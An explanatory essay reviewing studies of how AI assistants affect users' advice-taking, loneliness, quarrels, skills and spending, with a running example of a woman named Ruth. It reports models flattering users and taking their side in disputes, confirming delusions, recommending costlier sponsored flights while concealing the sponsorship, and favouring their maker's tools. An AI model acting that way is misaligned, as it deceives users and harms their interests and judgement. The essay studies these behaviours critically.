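An assistant's advice can do little good or harm unless people follow it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether people do, using a representative British sample of 2,302. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of eight versions of the assistant or to a control group that talked to it about hobbies. About 95 per cent answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

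By then, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent in the hobby group, who also got tips from the assistant. People with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62 per cent of them still said they had. How much was at stake made no clear difference. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't rely on the assistant any less when the consequences are greater. The worry is reasonable, but people with serious problems also have more reason to act, and the researchers had only people's own reports of what they did.

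*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and others in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

The eight versions differed in whether the assistant was told to follow safe practice, whether it was told to give concrete steps, and whether it could see the person's questionnaire answers and background. Only the personal information affected how many people followed the advice, raising the share from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The researchers think the effect could be larger with an assistant that remembers dozens of conversations, and Ruth's assistant has read every text Paul has sent her since April.

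The advice itself was rarely dangerous. The team trained a model on the judgements of clinicians, careers coaches and relationship counsellors to block harmful replies before anyone saw them. The researchers later reviewed the blocked replies and found that 0.09 per cent of all the assistant's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. This result is reassuring about short conversations on everyday problems, but less informative about people in crisis, whom the team didn't set out to recruit.

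### Feeling better, for a while

The most favourable evidence concerns loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further week-long study, the chatbot continued to reduce loneliness from day to day. Much of the benefit seemed to come from feeling heard.

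An hour of feeling less lonely is worth having even if it doesn't help the next day. Measurements taken just before and after a conversation can't show whether the relief lasts.

Luettgau and colleagues followed people for longer. They combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score and compared the people who had received personal advice with the hobby group. Straight after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on a problem. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. People who followed the advice said it had made them feel better, but people who followed tips about their hobbies said so just as much.

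Everyone in the trial talked to an assistant, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. A general questionnaire can also miss the effects of a single conversation. Someone who finally books a physiotherapist, or stops applying for jobs she doesn't want, may be better off in ways that her mood doesn't reflect three weeks later. The trial is still evidence against the idea that discussing one's problems with an assistant improves people's mood more than discussing anything else with it.

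An average can hide harm to a few people, so the team also counted individuals. In each group, roughly 6 to 8 per cent of people got noticeably worse on the depression or anxiety questions, or moved past the score that suggests a disorder. The rates were similar in the hobby group and the others. Without the hobby group for comparison, readers might have concluded that the assistant's advice had harmed one person in fifteen.

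A benefit may take more than 20 minutes to appear. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants talk to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The assistant was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which they adjusted with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it writes. Adding this vector made the model relationship-seeking, so that it joked, expressed affection, and claimed feelings and experiences of its own. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five strengths, from −1 to 1.

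After a month, people with the warm versions and people with the cold ones had the same average emotional health, a measure that combined scores for mood, anxiety and wellbeing. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way. The difference in loneliness and social ties was 0.04, also within the range of chance. Margins that narrow would have revealed all but a very small average effect, so this is good evidence that warmth in an assistant neither helps nor harms the ordinary user's mood over a month. It doesn't show whether having an assistant helps or harms people, because here too everybody had one.

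The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the warmth. The study also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy debates. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the emotional group than in the policy group. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the model only once. The policy group was doing a little better than these people, and the emotional group was doing about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time that could have gone to something more beneficial. The comparison with one-time users is weaker than the others because people weren't randomly assigned to talk once or for a month.

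Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran another four-week randomised trial, with 981 people. They varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether people talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People who talked about personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose freely, but also tended to depend less on the chatbot emotionally. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less. However, daily use wasn't randomly assigned, and lonely people may choose to talk for longer.

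Some people do seem to benefit for longer than an evening. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used a therapy chatbot built by the researchers improved more over four weeks than those on a waiting list. The participants had more room to improve than a random sample of the public, and the chatbot had a narrower purpose than ChatGPT. Comparison with a waiting list also favours the chatbot, because people on the list know they are getting nothing. Luettgau and colleagues say that researchers do not yet agree about the long-term effects of such products.

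### Liking it less and missing it more

Warmth made no difference to how people were doing after a month, but it did change how they felt about the assistant. In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and begun to like the cold ones more. They rated both about equally helpful throughout.

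People with the warm versions became more attached. Each week the researchers asked how sad people felt when the conversations ended. The warm group scored 6 points higher on average, and their scores rose faster over the month. Their interest in having an AI companion in future was also about 6 points higher, an effect that didn't appear among people who had talked to the model only once.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting and liking, which Berridge found in rats. The evidence is suggestive. Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the assistant, but they would also be sad to lose something good. The researchers respond that in a healthy relationship a deeper sense of being understood replaces the fading novelty, whereas here that sense declined in every group.

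At the end, participants could say goodbye to the assistant, and 44 per cent did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had used it only once. Some of this is politeness. People often said goodbye to the coldest version as well, and one in six of them felt worse afterwards.

The researchers also grouped people by whether their liking for the assistant and their wanting to use it had each gone up or down. Twenty-three per cent wanted it more while liking it less, which they call a sign of dependency forming. That figure isn't striking, since random changes would put about a quarter of people in each of the four possible combinations. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern, and among those who also discussed emotional matters, it was one more for every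 11.

Attachment and the wish for future companionship both peaked at a warmth of about 0.5, and people found the warmest version off-putting. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 commercial and open models on the same scale. Scores had risen steadily since 2023, and the typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28, a little over halfway from unadjusted Llama to the warmth that made people most attached.

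### Quarrels, apologies and friends

None of the questionnaires would show whether Ruth had become worse at getting on with Paul. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied people's quarrels directly. The researchers first tested how readily 11 models took the user's side. When users asked for advice or described bad behaviour, the models endorsed the user's actions or plans 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who is to blame for a quarrel, choosing only posts whose author had lost the vote. The models sided with the author in 51 per cent of them.

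Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person the forum had found at fault and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns.

| | Imagined quarrels | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How far people felt in the right, after a flattering assistant | 43 to 62% higher | 25% higher |
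| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21 to 28% lower | 10% lower |

In people's own quarrels, willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Using a warm, human tone or telling people that a person had written the reply made no difference to either result, so a provider can't solve the problem by making the assistant sound more like a machine or by labelling its answers as AI.

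Participants reported what they intended to do minutes after the conversation, and the experiments did not track whether anyone apologised. When the quarrels were real, nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. It is also hard to tell whether flattery made people stubborn or criticism made them sorry, because the flattering assistant was compared with a critical one rather than a neutral one. In the imagined quarrels, the critical assistant told people they were wrong, which was what the forum had decided.

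Ibrahim and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the quarrel experiments, separated these possibilities by comparing a flattering assistant with a neutral one, which gave several points of view and took no side. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with the flattering assistant neither blamed the other person more nor considered the other side less than those who used the neutral one. Blaming someone isn't the same as refusing to apologise, so both sets of results can be right. But they suggest that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from candour, because an assistant that tells people they behaved badly may make them readier to apologise.

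Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans to test the effects of flattery over time. People either had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no assistant. They chose from 16 topics on which the assistant's agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The assistants kept no memory between sessions.

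By the end of the study, people with the flattering assistant were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral one (an average of 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), though they hadn't started seeing other people less. The flattering assistant's users had also become almost as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends or family, while people with the neutral assistant still clearly preferred friends or family.

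The drop in satisfaction is the closest thing in these trials to evidence that a flattering assistant harms ordinary users over weeks, so it calls for caution. The researchers had planned to measure it but classed it as exploratory, meaning that any result would need confirming. Of their four main predictions, only the one about where people seek advice held up. Flattery didn't change how well people felt understood by others, how ready they were to admit they might be wrong, or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. Users' mood didn't differ between the assistants either.

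The proposed explanation is still plausible. People who used the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the assistant. With the flattering assistant, the difference was only 0.13 points, and the people for whom it had shrunk most tended to be the least satisfied with their social lives. People may have less patience with a friend who needs a story explained twice after using an assistant that understood it immediately.

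Even a single conversation can have some of this effect. In another of the team's experiments, with 592 people, those who had just talked to the flattering assistant expected to have to work harder to make a particular friend, relative or partner understand, and felt more strongly that they had talked about the matter enough. Both effects were small, and stronger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners, so Ruth might be more likely to stop confiding in her sister than to stop trying with Paul. Feeling that she has talked about it enough is no loss if talking it through was all she needed, but it is if she still needs to talk to Paul.

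### What 1.5 million conversations can show

People in trials know they are being watched. Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use, in a sample of Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, to find out how often an assistant leads people away from their own view of the world and their own values. They call this disempowerment and look for three forms of it. People may come to believe something false, let the assistant make their moral judgements, or hand over decisions that ought to reflect what they care about.

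A transcript seldom shows whether someone was harmed, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They compare it to the potential for harm in a visit to the doctor, who controls what patients learn about their illness and which drugs they can get, though most patients come away better informed. Software screened the conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the relevant ones as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for harm.

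Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude confirmed delusions or made things up. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like this daily. If moderate cases and the other two forms are included, the figure is about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent for health, and below 1 per cent for software development.

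Signs of actual harm were rarer. The user appeared to have adopted a false belief in about one conversation in 2,100, and to have acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. Both figures include conversations with moderate potential for harm, so they aren't subsets of the one in 1,300. Some users came to believe they were under surveillance, then ended relationships or sent accusing messages. Most of them still believed it when the conversation ended. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me".

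These rates could be wrong in either direction. Sharma and colleagues think they are probably too low, because people who regret something rarely return to the same conversation to say so. But they could also be too high, because a few grading mistakes matter a great deal when events are this rare. If the grader wrongly flagged a false belief in one ordinary conversation in 2,000, that alone would account for the whole figure. When the team checked the grader against human ratings, over 95 per cent of its grades were within one level, which is accurate enough to spot broad patterns but not to count events this uncommon.

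The logs are better evidence of how such conversations go. Claude seldom invented the falsehood. More often, the user suggested something, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on that agreement and asked again. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, which is also what Ruth asks about. Users who handed over decisions asked Claude what to say, sent what it wrote, and came back to ask what to say next. They took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer to someone.

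In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. The team can't say how much the new models contributed. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

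### Do people prefer what serves them worse?

Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, consistently across subjects. The share was well below average when users seemed to have actually acted against their values or taken on moral judgements that weren't their own, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

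This fits the problem with early ratings, since someone who has come to believe in a plot against her doesn't know that anything is wrong and is grateful for the help. But the method itself produces part of the pattern, because the grader recognises a regretted action largely by the user's expressions of regret, and people who are expressing regret seldom give a thumbs-up. The ratings also can't show that users would have liked a more careful answer less, because nobody offered them one.

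Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would score the same answers highly as users did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that took over someone's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They used the reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples of these. If it gave higher scores to answers that took over, those answers should have made up a larger share of the selections as the samples grew. Their share changed little, so the reward gap *g* in the formula from Shapira and colleagues was close to zero on average.

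That is better than you would expect from the thumbs-ups alone, but training with such a model would leave the tendency roughly unchanged. The prompts were artificial, and the grader was inconsistent. It sometimes passed the same advice merely because the assistant had added something like "but you know best."

Experiments can show preferences more directly, because people get to compare. In a preprint with the same title as the quarrel paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the flattering replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were keener to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk briefly to each of the study's three assistants, which were unlabelled, and choose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected if people had picked at random.

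People who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging assistant more often called its advice objective. In a different experiment by the same team, 228 people said what they would look for when discussing a personal situation. They wanted understanding and reassurance far more from someone close to them than from an AI system, and information about equally from both. They said they preferred an assistant that informs them, but when another group chose among real assistants, most picked the one that made them feel understood.

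An assistant that people like is working against their interests only if they prefer it to another assistant but fare worse with it. The quarrel experiments come closest to showing this. People preferred the flattering assistant and were less willing to make amends after using it. However, the experiments measured only intentions, and not making amends is worse for people only if they were in the wrong. The three-week trial also qualifies if its finding of lower social satisfaction is replicated. The Claude ratings are consistent with these results, but they include no comparison assistant, and for most of the conversations they concern harm that might have happened.

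In the month-long trial of warm and cold assistants, people liked the warm versions better, especially at first, but were neither better nor worse off for having them. The growing attachment would conflict with people's long-term interests if it led them to spend time on the assistant that they later wished they had spent elsewhere, but the trial was too short to show whether it did. In the 20-minute advice sessions, personal advice did no more for people's wellbeing than a chat about hobbies, which doesn't show that anyone preferred something worse.

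A lack of benefit can still matter to someone who was counting on the assistant for help, but it calls for a different response than harm does. A provider that learns its assistant is pleasant and harmless but doesn't help has little to fix except its advertising. However, none of these trials lasted longer than about a month. A trial that Ruth joined in April would have ended in May, when she still thought the assistant was helping.

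## Does help that saves effort cost people their skills?

The trials of personal conversations mostly asked people how they felt, but someone can feel fine while losing a skill she will need. Suppose Ruth's manager wants a sales summary by five o'clock, and Ruth asks an AI assistant for the spreadsheet formula. The formula works, but pasting it in may teach her very little, and she will need to understand such formulas if she is about to take over the monthly accounts.

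To find out whether help that saves effort makes people lose skills, researchers have to measure how well people do with the assistant, how well they do after they stop using it, and how much they think they have learned. A provider usually sees only how well they do with it.

### Practising with the answers to hand

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Some classes practised maths problems with an assistant much like ordinary ChatGPT, which would give the answer. Others had a version that gave hints the researchers had prepared with teachers' help. The rest had only their textbooks and notes. The trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

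During practice, pupils with the plain assistant scored 48 per cent higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with the hints scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without help, those who had used the plain assistant scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that those who had used the hints scored about the same as the textbook group. The hints therefore prevented the harm, but the higher practice scores did not lead to higher exam scores.

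Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 American adults for three shorter experiments. Participants worked through a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone, with the option to skip any of them.

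| Experiment | Solved alone, after using the assistant | Solved alone, never had it | Skipped, after using the assistant | Skipped, never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 people from the group without the assistant and only 6 from the group with it, so more weak students stayed in the assistant group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone first, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment was small enough to be due to chance, but it was clear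 again in the reading experiment.

Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds makes people expect problems to take less time, so working one out themselves feels like more effort than before. They also think people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them. Participants earned a flat fee however many problems they solved, so giving up didn't reduce their pay. They also took the final problems right after the earlier ones, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would have lasted even until the next day.

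In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the assistant. The people who asked for hints may have done better because they were more able or more motivated to begin with, rather than because asking for hints protected their skills. That was probably true of the 37 people who had the assistant but said they hadn't used it. They had practised unaided, just like the group without the assistant, but solved 89 per cent of the problems, compared with that group's 77 per cent.

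### When the assistant writes the code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, most with years of experience, as they learned an unfamiliar Python library. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for research of this kind.

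The programmers with the assistant weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But all 26 of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The gap in the quiz was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without the assistant had run into three errors and fixed them, compared with one for the typical programmer with it.

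Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the assistant's users by how they worked. The four people who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven others asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so the figures are only a hint that saving those two and a half minutes can lead people to learn much less.

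### An experiment in which AI helped people learn

The best evidence on the other side comes from Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool they liked, and supervisors watched to make sure the others didn't. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher, or 0.27 standard deviations. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and the essays they then wrote unaided were clearer and more relevant. The test had only five questions, so the immediate gain was about a third of a question per student.

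The students in the AI group spent less time drafting and more time reading and looking things up, which may explain much of the difference from the other experiments. The assistants that Bastani, Liu and Shen studied could do the same work the test would measure, such as solving equations or fixing code. Here the assistant could do the drafting, but the test covered facts and concepts. This explanation is incomplete, because the students' later essays improved too. The students also had a reason to learn, since their pay depended on how well they did, and more of them used AI to explain concepts than to draft text.

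Other studies fall in between. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Fan and others with 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.

### Can people tell what they have learned?

The Turkish pupils who had used ChatGPT didn't think it had made them learn less, according to The Hechinger Report. A provider probably couldn't have detected a problem from their ratings during practice.

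Adults have been better at judging how AI affects their learning. The programmers who used AI rated their learning lower than those who worked without it, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while students who hadn't used it overestimated the effect. The programmers gave their ratings after the quiz, which may have shown them what they didn't know. If so, working without the assistant for a few minutes could show people how much less they are learning when they use it.

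### A year of faster treatment plans

None of these experiments lasted more than a few weeks, and expertise takes years to build. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 staff of a North American hospital system who treat cancer with radiation or manage those who do. The staff had begun using RadPlan, the researchers' name for software that proposes how much radiation each part of the body should get. RadPlan isn't a conversational assistant, but like one, it gives busy people a good answer that they are free to check.

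Planning became 15 per cent faster, and the plans were slightly better. After a few months, some specialists began to worry. One said, "My intuition is rusting." A dosimetrist (a specialist who works out the doses) who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to do it during a workshop, they took longer than they used to.

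This evidence is much weaker than the experiments. It comes from interviews, observation and one informal exercise, with no comparison group, and the specialists may have misremembered how fast they once were. An administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good. The question was fair, because the patients' plans had improved. Ehsan and colleagues reply that staff who can no longer plan by hand can't step in when the software fails. Some specialists acted on this risk. One made a plan without RadPlan every week, and another had colleagues bet a coffee on what the software would propose.

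Evidence from other workplaces is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others in which AI helped customer-support staff learn, and one by Budzyń and others that found signs of lost skill among doctors who perform endoscopies.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

People often gain more than they lose when a tool replaces a skill. Sailors once found their position from the stars, and few people think sailors are worse off for using satellite positioning instead. Sharma and colleagues give this example and argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see their situation accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on their values.

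By this test, people can do without many of the skills an assistant takes over. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because people can fix syntax errors with a quick search or a question to an AI. Ruth can forget how to nest brackets in a spreadsheet, but she can't so easily do without the ability to notice that Paul has become distant or to ask him why, because she needs both to understand her situation and do something about it.

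The test is harder to apply to skills that lead to other skills. An adult with a phone has little need to subtract fractions by hand, but Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never learns to will struggle with algebra, and the child can't know yet whether algebra will matter to her. The test also depends on how reliable the replacement is. If a ship's satellite receiver fails in mid-ocean, somebody on board should be able to navigate by the stars, though not every passenger needs to learn how. A hospital could likewise keep a few people in practice at planning by hand.

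The skills that AI takes over may matter most for supervising AI. Denton and colleagues argue that people need expertise to write good instructions and to review what comes back, so heavy use of AI wears away the expertise that makes it safe to use. The programmers' results fit this argument, since those who used the assistant fell furthest behind at finding errors.

People often supervise work they couldn't do themselves. Someone who can't lay bricks can hire a builder and judge the wall by whether it stands, or pay a surveyor to inspect it. Automatic tests can do the same for code. Such checks work well when mistakes show up quickly and can be fixed. A wrong dose of radiation may not show for a long time and can't be undone, so somebody has to spot the error in the treatment plan. Supervisors therefore most need the skill themselves where results come late. Better software doesn't solve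 this problem, because supervisors who rarely see errors get little practice at spotting them. Ehsan and colleagues found that veterans seemed to know when to distrust RadPlan, while newer staff, who had never planned much without it, were sometimes too confident even in complex cases.

### Hints instead of answers

The Turkish trial suggests that designing an assistant to teach at least prevents harm. Some designs have done better. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which maths help written by ChatGPT raised scores by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for people who had no help. Gains from help written by human tutors didn't differ reliably from those with ChatGPT's. This was an easier comparison than in the Turkish trial, where pupils without AI still had their textbooks and notes. *Unlocking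 potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring programme for disadvantaged students whose AI could discuss strategy but wasn't allowed to give answers. It concludes that AI with such limits can help students manage their own learning.

The pupils in Turkey used whichever assistant their class had, but a student at home who tires of hints can get answers from another one. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. For this reason, Liu and colleagues expect a teaching mode to help only slightly, although they haven't tested one.

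Not everyone would be better off with a tutor. Ruth could reasonably want the formula at ten to five today and a lesson on it next week. If the lesson takes an hour and saves her three minutes each time she would have asked, she would have to use the formula twenty times to get the hour back. That would take 20 months if she needs it once a month. On time alone, asking again is often the better choice. The lesson is worth more if she is responsible for the accounts and has to notice when a total is wrong.

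The assistant can't tell from her wording alone which kind of help she needs, because it may be the same on both days. She could tell it if it offered her the choice. If she keeps putting the lesson off until next month, that may be present bias, as when she plans to avoid late nights but stays up anyway. She may also have decided that she will never need to write the formula herself. The record of her requests would look the same in both cases.

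## Whose interests does an assistant serve when its maker earns money from it?

If Ruth learns to write her own formulas, she will ask the assistant fewer questions. Whether that benefits the provider depends on how it makes money. If she pays a flat monthly fee, the provider saves the cost of answering those questions, but if it shows her advertisements, it has fewer chances to do so.

The people who run a provider may care a good deal about Ruth. But they also have investors, rivals and large computing bills, so we should ask what they would do if income were their only goal, and how much that would differ from what a good adviser would do.

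### What each kind of income rewards

Under a flat subscription, the provider earns most from Ruth if she keeps renewing and uses little computing. It has no reason to drag out her conversations about Paul and some reason to settle the matter quickly. But she only has to feel that the service is worth renewing, and comfort can produce that feeling as well as help can. Dependence can also keep her subscribed. If she can no longer do the monthly accounts without the assistant, she will probably renew whatever she thinks of it.

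Programmers and businesses often pay usage fees, which depend on how much text a model reads and writes, so its maker earns more from long answers and repeated attempts. The maker also has a reason to do good work, because a customer who can measure the results will go elsewhere if the bill rises and the results don't improve. But a customer who can't tell how much work the job needed can be overcharged, like a car owner whose garage keeps finding another fault.

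An assistant that writes software can also affect the customer's later bills, because it chooses which paid services the software will use. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes experiments in which Claude, given a free choice, chose Anthropic's development kit more than 80 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When the researchers told each model that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude didn't. This could happen without anyone planning it, since a model may have seen more of its maker's documentation in training.

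Advertisers pay for attention, especially from people who are about to buy something. If Ruth is planning a weekend away with Paul, she may be glad to see an advert for a hotel. But a provider that sells advertising gains whenever she comes back, and gains most when she talks about things she could buy. Spending an evening working out why she dreads the conversation with Paul might do her more good than a hotel, but it gives advertisers less to sell her.

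A provider could also steer the conversation towards things Ruth could buy. In *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025) consider a chatbot that suggests several follow-up questions and lets advertisers pay for some of them. They adapt an auction in which each winner pays the value the other bidders lose because it won, so no bidder gains by lying about what a slot is worth to them. Their version sells the suggested question together with the adverts that follow it. The paper is theoretical, but the idea is easy to apply to Ruth. After she pastes in Paul's latest text, the assistant might offer her "help with what to say to him" or "ideas for a weekend away together", and hotels would bid for the second suggestion.

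### A commission on the worse hotel

The provider earns a commission only if the user buys something, and usually earns more if the purchase is expensive. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to book a hotel, and only one of the two suitable hotels pays a commission, say 10 per cent.

| | Quiet hotel | Sponsored hotel |
|---|---|---|
| What the weekend is worth to Ruth | £300 | £280 |
| Price | £180 | £240 |
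| Ruth's gain | £120 | £40 |
| Provider's commission | £0 | £24 |

The sponsored hotel leaves Ruth £80 worse off and the provider £24 better off. An assistant that cared equally about Ruth and the provider would book the quiet hotel. An assistant would choose the sponsored one only if it valued a pound of commission more than 3.3 times as much as a pound to Ruth (80 divided by 24).

A provider that cares only about income gives no weight to Ruth's money, but it does care about losing her as a customer. If her future business is worth £150 in profit, booking the sponsored hotel is profitable as long as the chance that she finds out and leaves is below 16 per cent (24 divided by 150). She may well not find out, because she will know that the hotel cost £240 and was a little noisy, but not that the assistant passed over a better one.

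Charging every hotel the same percentage would reduce the problem but not remove it. The provider would then earn £18 from the quiet hotel and only £6 more by steering her to the other one, which would be profitable only if the risk of losing her was below 4 per cent. With a fixed fee per booking, the provider would earn nothing extra from the worse hotel.

### Do models favour sponsors?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models on a similar choice. Each model played a travel assistant whose standing instructions encouraged it to favour certain airlines, without requiring it to. The customer could take either of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers described the model's choice with a formula, here slightly rearranged:

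$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s$$

*P* is the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight. The prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights are *c*ₙ and *c*ₛ, *w* is the customer's wealth, and *r* is the commission rate. β measures how much the model responds to the customer's extra cost, and γ measures how much it responds to the company's commission. α measures any remaining tendency to recommend the sponsored flight.

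Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64 per cent) than to those who seemed poor (49 per cent). Most models generally favoured the sponsor strongly, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission, which ranged from 1 to 20 per cent. This suggests that they favoured the sponsor because they were told the company had sponsors, not because they worked out what it would earn.

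In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90 per cent of the time. In another experiment, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored flight and only wanted to book it. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. When models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average. A test for false statements would have missed this, because the researchers found none about either flight. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever praised the sponsored flight above the other, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship either.

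The travel site View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the models merely followed instructions, which is usually what people want from them, and that the experiment doesn't show ChatGPT or Gemini steering their real users. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one, and that richer travellers may prefer a better airline. The point about real users is correct, but a company that took commissions could write such an instruction, and the experiment shows that even a gentle one can work.

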